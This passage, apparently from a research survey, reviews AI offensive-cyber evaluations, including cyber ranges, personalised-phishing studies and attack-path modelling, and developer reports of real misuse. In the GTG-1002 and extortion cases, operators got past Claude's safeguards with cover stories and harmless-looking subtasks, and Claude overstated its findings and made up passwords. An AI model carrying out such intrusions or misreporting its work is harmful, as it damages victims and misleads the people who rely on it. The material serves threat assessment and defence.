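| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | – |

AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed two runs in ten, and later reported three. This difference is too small to matter, since a model with a one-in-four chance of finishing would complete exactly two of ten attempts 28% of the time and exactly three 25% of the time. Even the rise from three to six between the versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out that far ahead more than 10% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

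Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the first open-weight model known to have finished the range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it jointly with AISI in July. After the evaluators gave it access to the network, it succeeded once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. By then, the most capable US models had completed six and seven runs out of ten, with an average of 28.5 steps.

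In the same assessment, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 cases of ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the leading models succeeded in 20 cases on average. A model can evidently take over a weak corporate network without being able to write the most difficult exploits. One success in ten is also more serious than it sounds, because Moonshot has since released the model's weights and an attacker with the hardware can try as often as they like.

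### Decoys, dead ends and luck

The Last Ones has one intended path, and AISI keeps the range private. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) presents eight networks that other researchers can download and run. The networks contain 156 machines, of which only 43 lie on an attack path. The rest are decoys or supporting services, and an agent has to work out which machines are worth attacking. It can reach the deeper parts of a network only through machines it has already taken over. To prove each takeover, the agent leaves a file on the machine, and a program checks that the file is there.

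Each agent received the address of the entry point and had three attempts at each network, with at most 500 steps and two hours per attempt. The researchers repeated the test with hints that named the weaknesses and included a map of the network.

| Model | Success rate, average of three attempts | Success in at least one of three | Average with detailed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |
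| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts in which it refused to attack. All six models are older than today's leading models, so the percentages understate current ability. The reasons for failure will probably remain relevant for longer than the scores.

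Agents wasted many steps on machines that had no usable weakness and neglected what they could learn from machines they had already captured. On one network, the intended path began with breaking into a company wiki. The wiki held a password for the company's code store, which held the source code of another program in which the agent had to find a new flaw. The agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly, so they never found the rest of the path. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for this kind of work, also failed there.

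When Liu and colleagues gave the agents a map of the network that named no weaknesses, the share of targets taken in at least one of three attempts did not change on average. When they also named the weaknesses, the share rose by 13 percentage points. To use a map, an agent has to connect it with particular machines, flaws and passwords, and these agents did that poorly.

Results varied widely between attempts. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit against a messaging server, failed, and got no further with that machine. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the server. One attempt by Kimi 2.6 scored 12.2%, more than twice its average. A single attempt per agent can therefore give a score far above or below the agent's average.

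Some of the networks also had defences. Antivirus software removed files that agents had planted, and the agents changed the files and regained their foothold. On selected networks, another AI agent acted as a defender, responding to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. The attacking agents were much better at adapting to blocks than at avoiding detection. They repeatedly triggered honeypots (decoys that exist only to raise an alarm) and warnings in the logs.

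AGENTCYBERRANGE tests initial access separately, on 15 real web applications with 110 security flaws. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws without hints. It found 35% of those two interactions (such as clicks or logins) from the start page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. The Last Ones starts after an attacker has gained access to the network, so its scores leave out initial access, where agents often fail.

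### A network without a planted path

Most ranges contain weaknesses that their designers planted, which guarantees that a path exists. AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", has no such planted path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. The corporate, management and research parts have separate systems for accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the computers. The agent had to recover the stored form of the main administrator's password in the research part, and received no other instructions.

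Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

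The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which is the source of the "five hours" in several headlines. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Help Net Security quotes AISI's finding that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour.

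The jump from no successes to success in every attempt looks less abrupt beside the models' scores on individual tasks. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on exercises in attacking networks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 85% and 100%. Gaps of this size compound over a long chain of steps, though Zero Energy may also contain a single obstacle that GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past.

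Zero Energy answers the objection that agents can follow only a path somebody has laid for them, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the networks are too easy. A setup error allowed the models to reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although the models still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal login data from a captured machine, because the feature did not work properly in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security fixes, and the network was small. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services for their accounts and much of their security.

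Other differences may make real networks easier to attack than Zero Energy. Many are older and untidier, and the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many of them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness or a larger budget could improve them. The results are a floor for the models' skill on this network, but not a minimum success rate against real companies, whose networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that make attacks both easier and harder.

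The 23 successes in a row also came from a single network. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts on Zero Energy could have a true success rate there as low as about 78%, and this result can't show how often the same model would succeed on a different network with the same level of protection. AISI plans to correct the setup error and test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

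### Agents and professionals on a live network

A simulated network contains only what its designers thought to include. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, published by a Stanford-led team in December 2025, describes a test on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals, six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a harness the team developed, searched the network for flaws with the university's permission. ARTEMIS can divide the work among as many agents as the task requires, and it checks their findings before submitting them.

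ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the people, which is further evidence that performance depends heavily on the harness. ARTEMIS was good at checking large numbers of machines systematically and at following several leads at once. It raised more false alarms than the professionals did, and had trouble with programs that have to be operated through windows and buttons. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

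Participants were ranked on finding and reporting flaws and did not have to carry an attack through to a distant goal, so the result is stronger evidence about the early stages of an attack than about a whole chain. The professionals did at most ten hours of active work, whereas a normal assignment lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew of the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Only ten professionals and a handful of agents took part, so a different group of professionals could have changed the ranking. However, the agents used models from 2025, which current models have long since surpassed.

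In a smaller example, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in the computing platform its own engineers use. One found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The path required five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted this path either, and finding it cost less than £150 in tokens.

### What an attack costs

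Soon after the first complete runs of The Last Ones, a blogger objected in a post listed on bubbles.town that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. The objection was reasonable for a model that failed seven times in ten. At $60 an hour, 20 hours of expert work cost $1,200. An agent that completes three runs in ten needs, on average, a little over three runs per success, so it is cheaper than the expert only if a run costs less than $360.

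Later results have largely refuted this objection. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at a median cost of $168. A professional paid $60 an hour would have to take over that network in less than three hours to match that price. Open-weight models cost less per run. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but neither model finished The Last Ones.

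Token prices leave out some of an attacker's expenses. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, but a criminal would have to get past those safeguards or make do with an open-weight model, and would also need access to a victim's network. The comparison with an expert's wages also assumes that the attacker could hire an expert. Few experts would break into a hospital's network for $60 an hour, so a criminal may prefer an agent even where it costs more.

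### Defenders who respond

Nobody monitors the network in The Last Ones, so an agent can keep guessing passwords, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for it. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

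In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without defending AI agents, which strengthened the network, watched for intruders and reacted to them. On two networks, of six and 30 machines, the attacking agent captured every flag when unopposed and none against the best arrangement of defenders. On a range modelled on military intelligence work, the number of captured machines fell from 16 to zero. The defenders were less effective in a simulated company, where the attacker still got in but took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines.

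On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the intruder ten times sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it then failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

These results have limitations. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for the firm that supplied several of the ranges. The experiments date from spring 2026, before the Astra models. In one setup, the defender had administrator rights on every machine and could change anything, whereas a real security team has to keep the company running while it secures the network. The attacking agents also sometimes looked up published solutions, which can raise scores on any range that has been public for a while. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, so the models it tested could not have done this.

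The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on a defended network and scored them using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, not what the models reported doing. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full administrator control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The models issued one command at a time without a supporting software harness, so their ranking may not hold for attackers who build a harness.

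Stealth seems to have improved much less than other attack skills. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although only the newer model could solve Zero Energy. Irregular also saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, and half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15. A team that noticed the intruder in the first few hours and knew which accounts to lock would have had time to stop it.

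## Experiments on building models of organisations

Agents on practice networks often fail because they don't connect things they have already found, such as a password on one machine and a login page on another. An organisational model records such connections among people, suppliers and machines. Researchers have tested how well AI systems can build parts of such a model. Profiles of individual people are the easiest part to test, because a researcher can send messages based on the profiles and count how many recipients click.

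### What the model contains

The model has three layers. The people layer records the organisation's staff and their roles, managers and habits, such as the accounts department paying bills on Thursdays. The systems layer lists machines, accounts and what each account is allowed to do. The layer of outside ties covers suppliers, services that several organisations share, and trusted applications, which are other companies' programs with standing permission to read the organisation's mail or files.

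A fact from one layer is often of little use until an attacker combines it with a fact from another. An attacker who knows only that Ines works in accounts can send her a vague message about an overdue bill. If they also know that she can approve payments of up to 20,000 euros on her own and that a certain cleaning firm bills her every month, they can imitate that firm and ask for a plausible sum.

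The model helps an attacker decide whom to deceive. The most senior person is often not the best target, since a help-desk worker who can reset passwords may be more useful than the managing director. The model also shows which machines and accounts lead to the goal, and it helps an intruder judge what stolen data is worth. A draft contract is worth little to most people but a great deal to a rival bidder if the company is up for sale. In an extortion case that Anthropic reported, the attacker based ransom demands on the victims' financial records.

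Much of the information about who works at an organisation is public, on staff pages and professional networks. Suppliers often advertise who their customers are, and companies name the software they use in job advertisements. Permissions are rarely visible from the outside, so an intruder usually has to work them out after getting in.

### A small company as a graph

Suppose an attacker wants to copy the customer database of a dental supplies wholesaler. The model of the organisation can be a graph in which each point is a machine or an account, and a link from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second. In this example, the graph has eight points, including the attacker's position outside the company.

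| From | To | Why the link exists |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Main website | The website has a known flaw |
| Main website | Staff wiki | Both use the same password |
| Staff wiki | Technician's computer | The technician runs files from the wiki |
| Technician's computer | Administrator account | The technician logs in there as administrator |
| Administrator account | Customer database | Administrators can open everything |
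| Outside | Supplier's account | Someone at the supplier may fall for a deceptive message |
| Supplier's account | Invoice server | The supplier installed the server and kept full rights to it |
| Invoice server | Customer database | Invoices need customers' details |

The route through the website has five links and the route through the supplier has three. If each link works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the website route succeeds 33% of the time and the supplier route 51%. An attacker who can try both gets in about 67% of the time.

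A scan of the wholesaler's machines would find the flaw in the website, and repairing it would lower the attacker's chance from 67% to 51%. Removing the supplier's rights to the invoice server would close the short route and lower the chance to 33%. No scan from outside would reveal those rights. An attacker has to learn that the supplier exists, what it installed and what access it kept to find the short route.

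The attacker's record may also be wrong. If the wholesaler closed the supplier's account last spring, the attacker gains nothing by deceiving someone at the supplier and may alert both companies. An ordinary program can find the shortest route through a graph like this in a fraction of a second, but filling in the right links is harder.

### Profiles built from an email address

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested automatic profiling on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. They worked with the university's security office and made the experiment part of its regular training.

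The researchers started with only email addresses. A program searched the web for each address and found public information on 4,010 people. AI models then picked out the information about the address's owner, condensed it into a profile, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote a message. The researchers read every message before it went out and removed four as inappropriate, but did not improve any. For comparison, a phishing expert wrote personalised messages to 100 randomly chosen people, with five minutes of research and two of writing for each. Other employees received a generic message, written either by a person or by an AI model.

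Employees clicked on the link in 3.9% of the generic messages delivered, 10.4% of those that the AI models had personalised and 24.2% of those that the expert had personalised. As a share of all messages sent, the figure for the AI-personalised messages was 10.0%.

Automatic personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 compared with generic messages sent to people with public information. Czybik and colleagues sent such generic messages to 600 people, and 32 of the 547 that arrived led to a click (5.9%). They conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, which overstates the effect because most of the generic messages went to people without public information, who clicked less often.

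The researchers had expected that a richer profile would make a more convincing message. They found the opposite.

| Public information about the recipient | Clicked on AI-personalised message | Clicked on generic message |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it combines both kinds of generic message and rests on just 10 to 12 clicks per row. It suggests that people with a large public presence are not more careful in general. Automatic personalisation made almost no difference for them. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the AI models paraphrasing long profiles more freely and losing the specific details. Their measurements only weakly support this, since the median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the message was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. The models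 also mostly wrote conference invitations and offers of collaboration, which may matter more, because a well-known professor gets many of those and may have learned to ignore them.

The expert did more than twice as well as the AI models, which had the same web pages and list of senders. Fluent writing does not explain the gap, because the two generic messages did about equally well, with 4.1% for the one a person wrote and 3.7% for the AI-written one. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at another university, which similarly found that AI-written messages that seemed to come from a colleague worked as well as those by communications professionals. The expert in Braunschweig was probably better at choosing which detail would matter to the recipient. A single expert wrote all 100 messages, though, and another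 might have done better or worse.

The AI models were also small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and dated from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers ran them on their own machines, partly to protect the employees' data and partly to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles, but Czybik and colleagues give no click rates for it.

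Each automatically personalised message cost about three cents and took 45 seconds on a single graphics processor. At the observed rates, one processor could produce about 190 clicks in a day, compared with roughly 16 for an expert working eight hours.

How much an attacker gains from personalising messages depends on the organisational model. In a firm of 50 people who click independently, a generic message with a 5.9% click rate has a 95% chance of deceiving at least one of them, and automatic personalisation raises that to more than 99%. If the attacker must deceive Ines, because only she can approve payments, the chance is 6% with a generic message, 10% with an automatically personalised one and 24% with one from an expert. Personalisation therefore matters most when the attacker already knows whom to target.

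The click rates were lower because the university trains its staff regularly and told them, a week before the first messages, that a phishing exercise was coming. The university also set its spam filter to let the messages through, which raised the rates, though probably not by much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages when the researchers tested it. Nobody had to enter a password after clicking, so the experiment can't show how many accounts an attacker would have captured.

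### Why an earlier study found higher rates

In a smaller, earlier experiment, AI-generated phishing messages drew about as many clicks as messages written by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a control message adapted from ordinary spam, 54% for messages by human experts, 54% for fully automated messages and 56% for automated messages that a person could correct.

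| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 paid volunteers from universities | 7,741 university employees |
| What recipients expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing exercise within weeks |
| What the AI system knew at the start | Affiliation and field of work | Email address |
| AI models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small open-weight models |
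| Messages by human experts | One message for the whole group | One message per person |
| Click rate: generic, AI, expert | 12%, 54%, 54% | 3.9%, 10.0%, 24.2% |

The volunteers had signed up for emails based on their background, so an offer from a research project in their own field was roughly what they expected. The employees in Braunschweig had not signed up for any emails and had instructions to delete anything suspicious. This difference in recruitment and setting affects every kind of message, while the differences in AI models and starting information affect only the automatic ones.

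This allows a rough estimate of how much each contributed. The experts' click rate was a little over twice as high in the earlier study, and so was the rate for generic messages if the 5.9% from Braunschweig is used as the baseline. AI can't have caused either difference. The rate for automatic messages was more than five times as high. Recruitment and setting therefore seem to explain a factor of about two, which leaves another factor of two or more for the stronger models and the better starting information.

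The tie between AI and human experts is weaker evidence of equal skill than it appears, because Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one message for all 25 people in their group, while the AI system researched each person and wrote to them individually. In Braunschweig, where the expert also wrote to each person individually, there was no tie. Heiding and colleagues could also easily have missed a large difference, because with 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 72%.

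The larger study is a much better guide to how warned employees behave at work. Its 10.0% rate is probably too low for an attack with current models, because open-weight models are now much better than the ones it used. The expert reached 24.2% with the same public information, so a much higher rate is possible.

More recent studies have mostly avoided sending messages to people who do not expect them. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judge messages that contain more and more information about their workplace, and say what they would do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rate how suspicious messages look, on the grounds that a direct test would raise serious ethical problems. Such studies can show which details make a message believable, but they can't replace measuring click rates, because people reading a message for a researcher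 pay more attention to it than they would during a busy workday.

### Errors in the profiles

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues measured how accurately AI agents collect personal data. They gave the agents the names of ten leading universities and asked them to list the computer science professors with their contact details. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly named 612 professors. It found the right email address for 94.6% of them and the right telephone number for 62.4%. The scoring was generous, since a detail counted as correct if any of five attempts produced it. Collecting the data cost about two cents per person.

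Web access accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the same model listed 1,384 professors from memory, and only 795 of them were members of those departments.

The agents then had to name the students in 50 professors' research groups, a task close to working out a reporting line. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found over 90% of the students, and over 90% of the names it gave were right. However, it mostly had to find a list on the professor's website, and few companies publish who works for whom.

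Agents profile people less accurately when they can find less written about them. Kim and colleagues also had agents write messages based on the email addresses of 60 volunteers, who then checked what the messages got right. At most 12.1% of academics found nothing accurate in a given type of message, but the figure reached 40.7% among people with other jobs, even when the agent could search the web. A profiling system that works on university staff may therefore do much worse on the employees of a haulage firm.

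Kim and colleagues also report a click rate of up to 46.67%, which is the share of volunteers who said in a survey that they would click. Nobody received the messages by email, so the figure doesn't measure the same thing as Heiding and colleagues' similar result. The highest rate was for messages whose sender seemed to belong to a different organisation from the recipient's. The researchers suggest that people are less able to recognise a false address when they don't know the organisation well. If so, an organisation's outside ties would be useful even to an attacker who has no access to the supplier.

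Heiding and colleagues rated 88% of their profiles as accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little information, and 4% described somebody else. The volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field, which made them easy to tell apart from people with the same name. Czybik and colleagues had only email addresses and noticed that their models sometimes merged people with similar names, but did not report an error rate.

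*Artificial Scams*, Maroni's master's thesis from Milan, examined the effect of such errors and found that a message needs the recipient's correct name to be credible. That is plausible, but only 28 students received personalised messages, and the 28 who received a generic one came from a different group.

A wrong profile in a mass mailing costs the attacker a few cents and may make the recipient suspicious. Errors are riskier inside a network, where one failed login can expose the intruder.

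### A structured record of the network

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving an AI agent a structured record of the network it is attacking. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Some imitate real companies' networks, and all contain planted weaknesses, such as known flaws and passwords stored as plain text.

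Existing harnesses did badly on them. In a sample of runs with the best one, 47% to 90% of the agent's actions, depending on the model and the network, were unrelated to any workable attack. The harness also kept everything in the model's working memory, and one command added more than 30,000 characters of file names.

The researchers' own harness, Incalmo, keeps its findings in a database that lists the machines found, the services they run, their flaws and the passwords collected. Ordinary programs update it after every step, and another program searches it for routes to a chosen machine, much as one would search the wholesaler's graph. The AI model plans the attack in five broad kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs without AI carry them out.

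When both used Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks and the best existing harness succeeded on three. Success meant reaching at least one valuable machine or file in at least one of five attempts. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, but found everything of value on only nine.

One of the networks is modelled on the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Incalmo first took over a web server that gave it no further access. It then took over a second one, found a stored password there, used it to open the databases and copied the data from all 48 within 54 minutes.

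The record explains only part of the jump from three networks to 37. Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo in turn and tested it on ten networks with ten different models. The full system succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks, depending on the model. When the AI model could no longer consult the record or the route finder, the system succeeded on one to five fewer. When the model had the record but had to choose among small technical steps instead of the five broad tasks, it never succeeded. The ready-made tasks were therefore essential, and the record helped considerably. The record may help more than this test shows, because the programs that carried out the tasks could still use it after the AI model had lost access.

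In the AGENTCYBERRANGE tests, by contrast, agents gained nothing on average from a map that named no weaknesses. Incalmo's record links each machine to its known flaws and works out the routes, so the AI model does not have to. That would explain why small models with Incalmo did better on nine of the ten networks than large models with the best existing harness.

Incalmo failed on three networks, all of which the agent needed to scan from outside and then again from a machine inside. The AI model did not seem to account for the possibility that the two scans would give different results. A graph of an organisation depends on where the attacker scans from, because a firewall may hide a database from the internet but leave it open to the machine next to it. The AI model also often stopped after its first success, although the record listed further routes it could have requested.

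The networks had no defenders, and Incalmo used only flaws that already had exploits. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need less help with planning. A route finder that tries every combination works for a few hundred machines, according to Singer and colleagues, but large companies have many thousands.

### Roles, permissions and suppliers

Incalmo records machines, flaws and passwords, but not job titles, reporting lines or suppliers. Singer and colleagues suggest that a later version should reason about permissions in finer detail. The phishing studies cover individuals but few of the links between them. None of these experiments had an agent work out who can approve a payment, which supplier still has access or which application can read the director's mail, and then checked the answers against the organisation's own records. There is therefore little direct evidence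 on the most valuable parts of an organisational model.

Complete attacks provide some indirect evidence that agents can model organisations. A model that took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened practice network, must have worked out which accounts open which machines, and agents have also mapped networks in real intrusions. But success shows only that the agent had one workable route, and the rest of its map may have been wrong or missing.

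A direct test would also need a better measure than the share of correct entries. In the wholesaler's graph, a record that lacks one of the eight links is still 88% complete. If the link from the staff wiki to the technician's computer is missing, the attacker can still take the short route through the supplier, but if the supplier's right to access the invoice server is missing, only the five-step route through the website is left.

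## What AI developers have reported about misuse of their own systems

Researchers can rarely observe attackers at work, but many attackers rent AI models from companies that can review their requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published accounts of misuse that draw on records of such requests. Unlike the tests on practice networks, these accounts involve real victims, but outsiders can verify very little in them.

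### What a developer can see

Everything an agent's model reads and writes passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can follow an intrusion command by command and measure how long a person took to reply. The developer sees the victim's network only through the output of the agent's tools. If the attacker copies files by hand or sells them, the developer may never find out.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that seemed to use several AI models. If they did, each developer would have seen only part of their work. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has a record of what they did with it.

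AI agents sometimes report successes they have not had, so the developer has to confirm a break-in before counting it and may need the victim's help to do so.

Developers' reports can show that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, but not how common it is. A developer can report only the misuse that its filters or investigators notice, and it chooses which of those cases to publish. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, but has described only a small number of operations in detail. It warns that the cases in its latest report are not typical. OpenAI's threat report for June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), contains no intrusions, but people may still have been using ChatGPT for them.

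### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money by threatening to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. During the break-ins, it searched the victims' networks, identified important servers and collected passwords. The criminal had given it a file of preferred methods, with a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take.

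Claude then read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the report elsewhere mentions demands above $500,000. Each note cited the victim's exact finances and number of employees, and included threats tailored to the regulations in its industry. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that listed alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it.

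After the theft, Claude used a model of the victim organisation to work out what would hurt it and how much it could pay. It is unclear how well Claude did this, because Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid, and the ransom notes and plans it published are simulated examples.

In another case from the same report, a Chinese group used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and apparently broke into major telecommunications providers and government databases. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 kinds of activity in a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It mostly wrote code, analysed results and gave advice, while people carried out the steps of the attack.

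### GTG-1002, phase by phase

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

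The group had built its own harness around Claude Code. The harness divided an attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own, gave them to several agents, and tracked the attack's progress between sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate |
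| 2. Studying targets | Mapped machines, services and ways of logging in, for several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| 3. Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the exploitation |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected login data and tested which systems accepted it | Approved the use of the login data and access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it | Approved what to take |
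| 6. Keeping records | Documented everything found and done | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the AI system did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a summary published with the report, Anthropic adds that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". This matches one of the four degrees of human involvement, in which a person intervenes at a few decision points.

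The report gives times for two typical sequences. In the first, the agents took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and look around inside, and a person spent two to ten minutes approving the exploit. In the second, the agents took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. People thus accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time. Even if each of the 30 targets had required six 20-minute reviews, the total would have been 60 hours, or a week and a half of work for one person.

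The approvals may have restrained the attack less than they seem to. In the first sequence, Claude had already tested the exploit and received a response confirming that it worked before anyone approved its use.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. People had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

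### Exploiting flaws and sorting what was inside

The exploitation in this campaign was fairly ordinary, and Anthropic notes that the group relied little on advanced exploits. In the example Anthropic describes, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make the victim's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. It researched the technique, wrote an exploit for that server and used it to gain a foothold. The tools were mostly free programs that security testers commonly use, such as network scanners and password crackers.

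Inside the networks, Claude tried stolen login details on one internal system after another and recorded which accounts opened which services and with what permissions. These records contained much of the information needed to model an organisation's systems. In one database, Claude identified the accounts with the highest privileges and created a new account to keep its access. At one technology company, it identified proprietary information in its search results and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service.

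A failed login reveals a wrong entry about an account, but if Claude rates a valuable document as worthless, the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody opens the file. Anthropic lists only errors that somebody could check, and it gives no error rate for Claude's judgments of value.

The nonprofit MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry on the campaign. The entry lists exploitation, account discovery, network mapping and data collection separately, which makes it a convenient index. Almost every line cites Anthropic's report, however, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

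### The dispute over GTG-1002

Critics objected most to the impression that the attack had run by itself. Ars Technica titled its article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Some of Anthropic's wording contributed to this impression, such as its description of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". A day after publication, the company also corrected its summary, which had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests, often several per second.

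Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave a more modest account of the campaign's autonomy in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had built the harness, which was the hardest part. Claude also had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before it could start testing them. Klein called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and estimated that, without Claude, it would have taken a team of about ten people.

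Another reason the 80–90% figure is weak evidence of independence is that Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude. The company can see work that passes through the model, but mostly cannot see planning meetings, programming done elsewhere or manual checks, so the figure is probably too high.

According to Klein, the group was active mainly from nine to six, did not work at weekends and seemed to take a Chinese public holiday off. He offered this as minor evidence of who was behind the campaign. The schedule also suggests that the agents seldom ran for long while nobody was at work.

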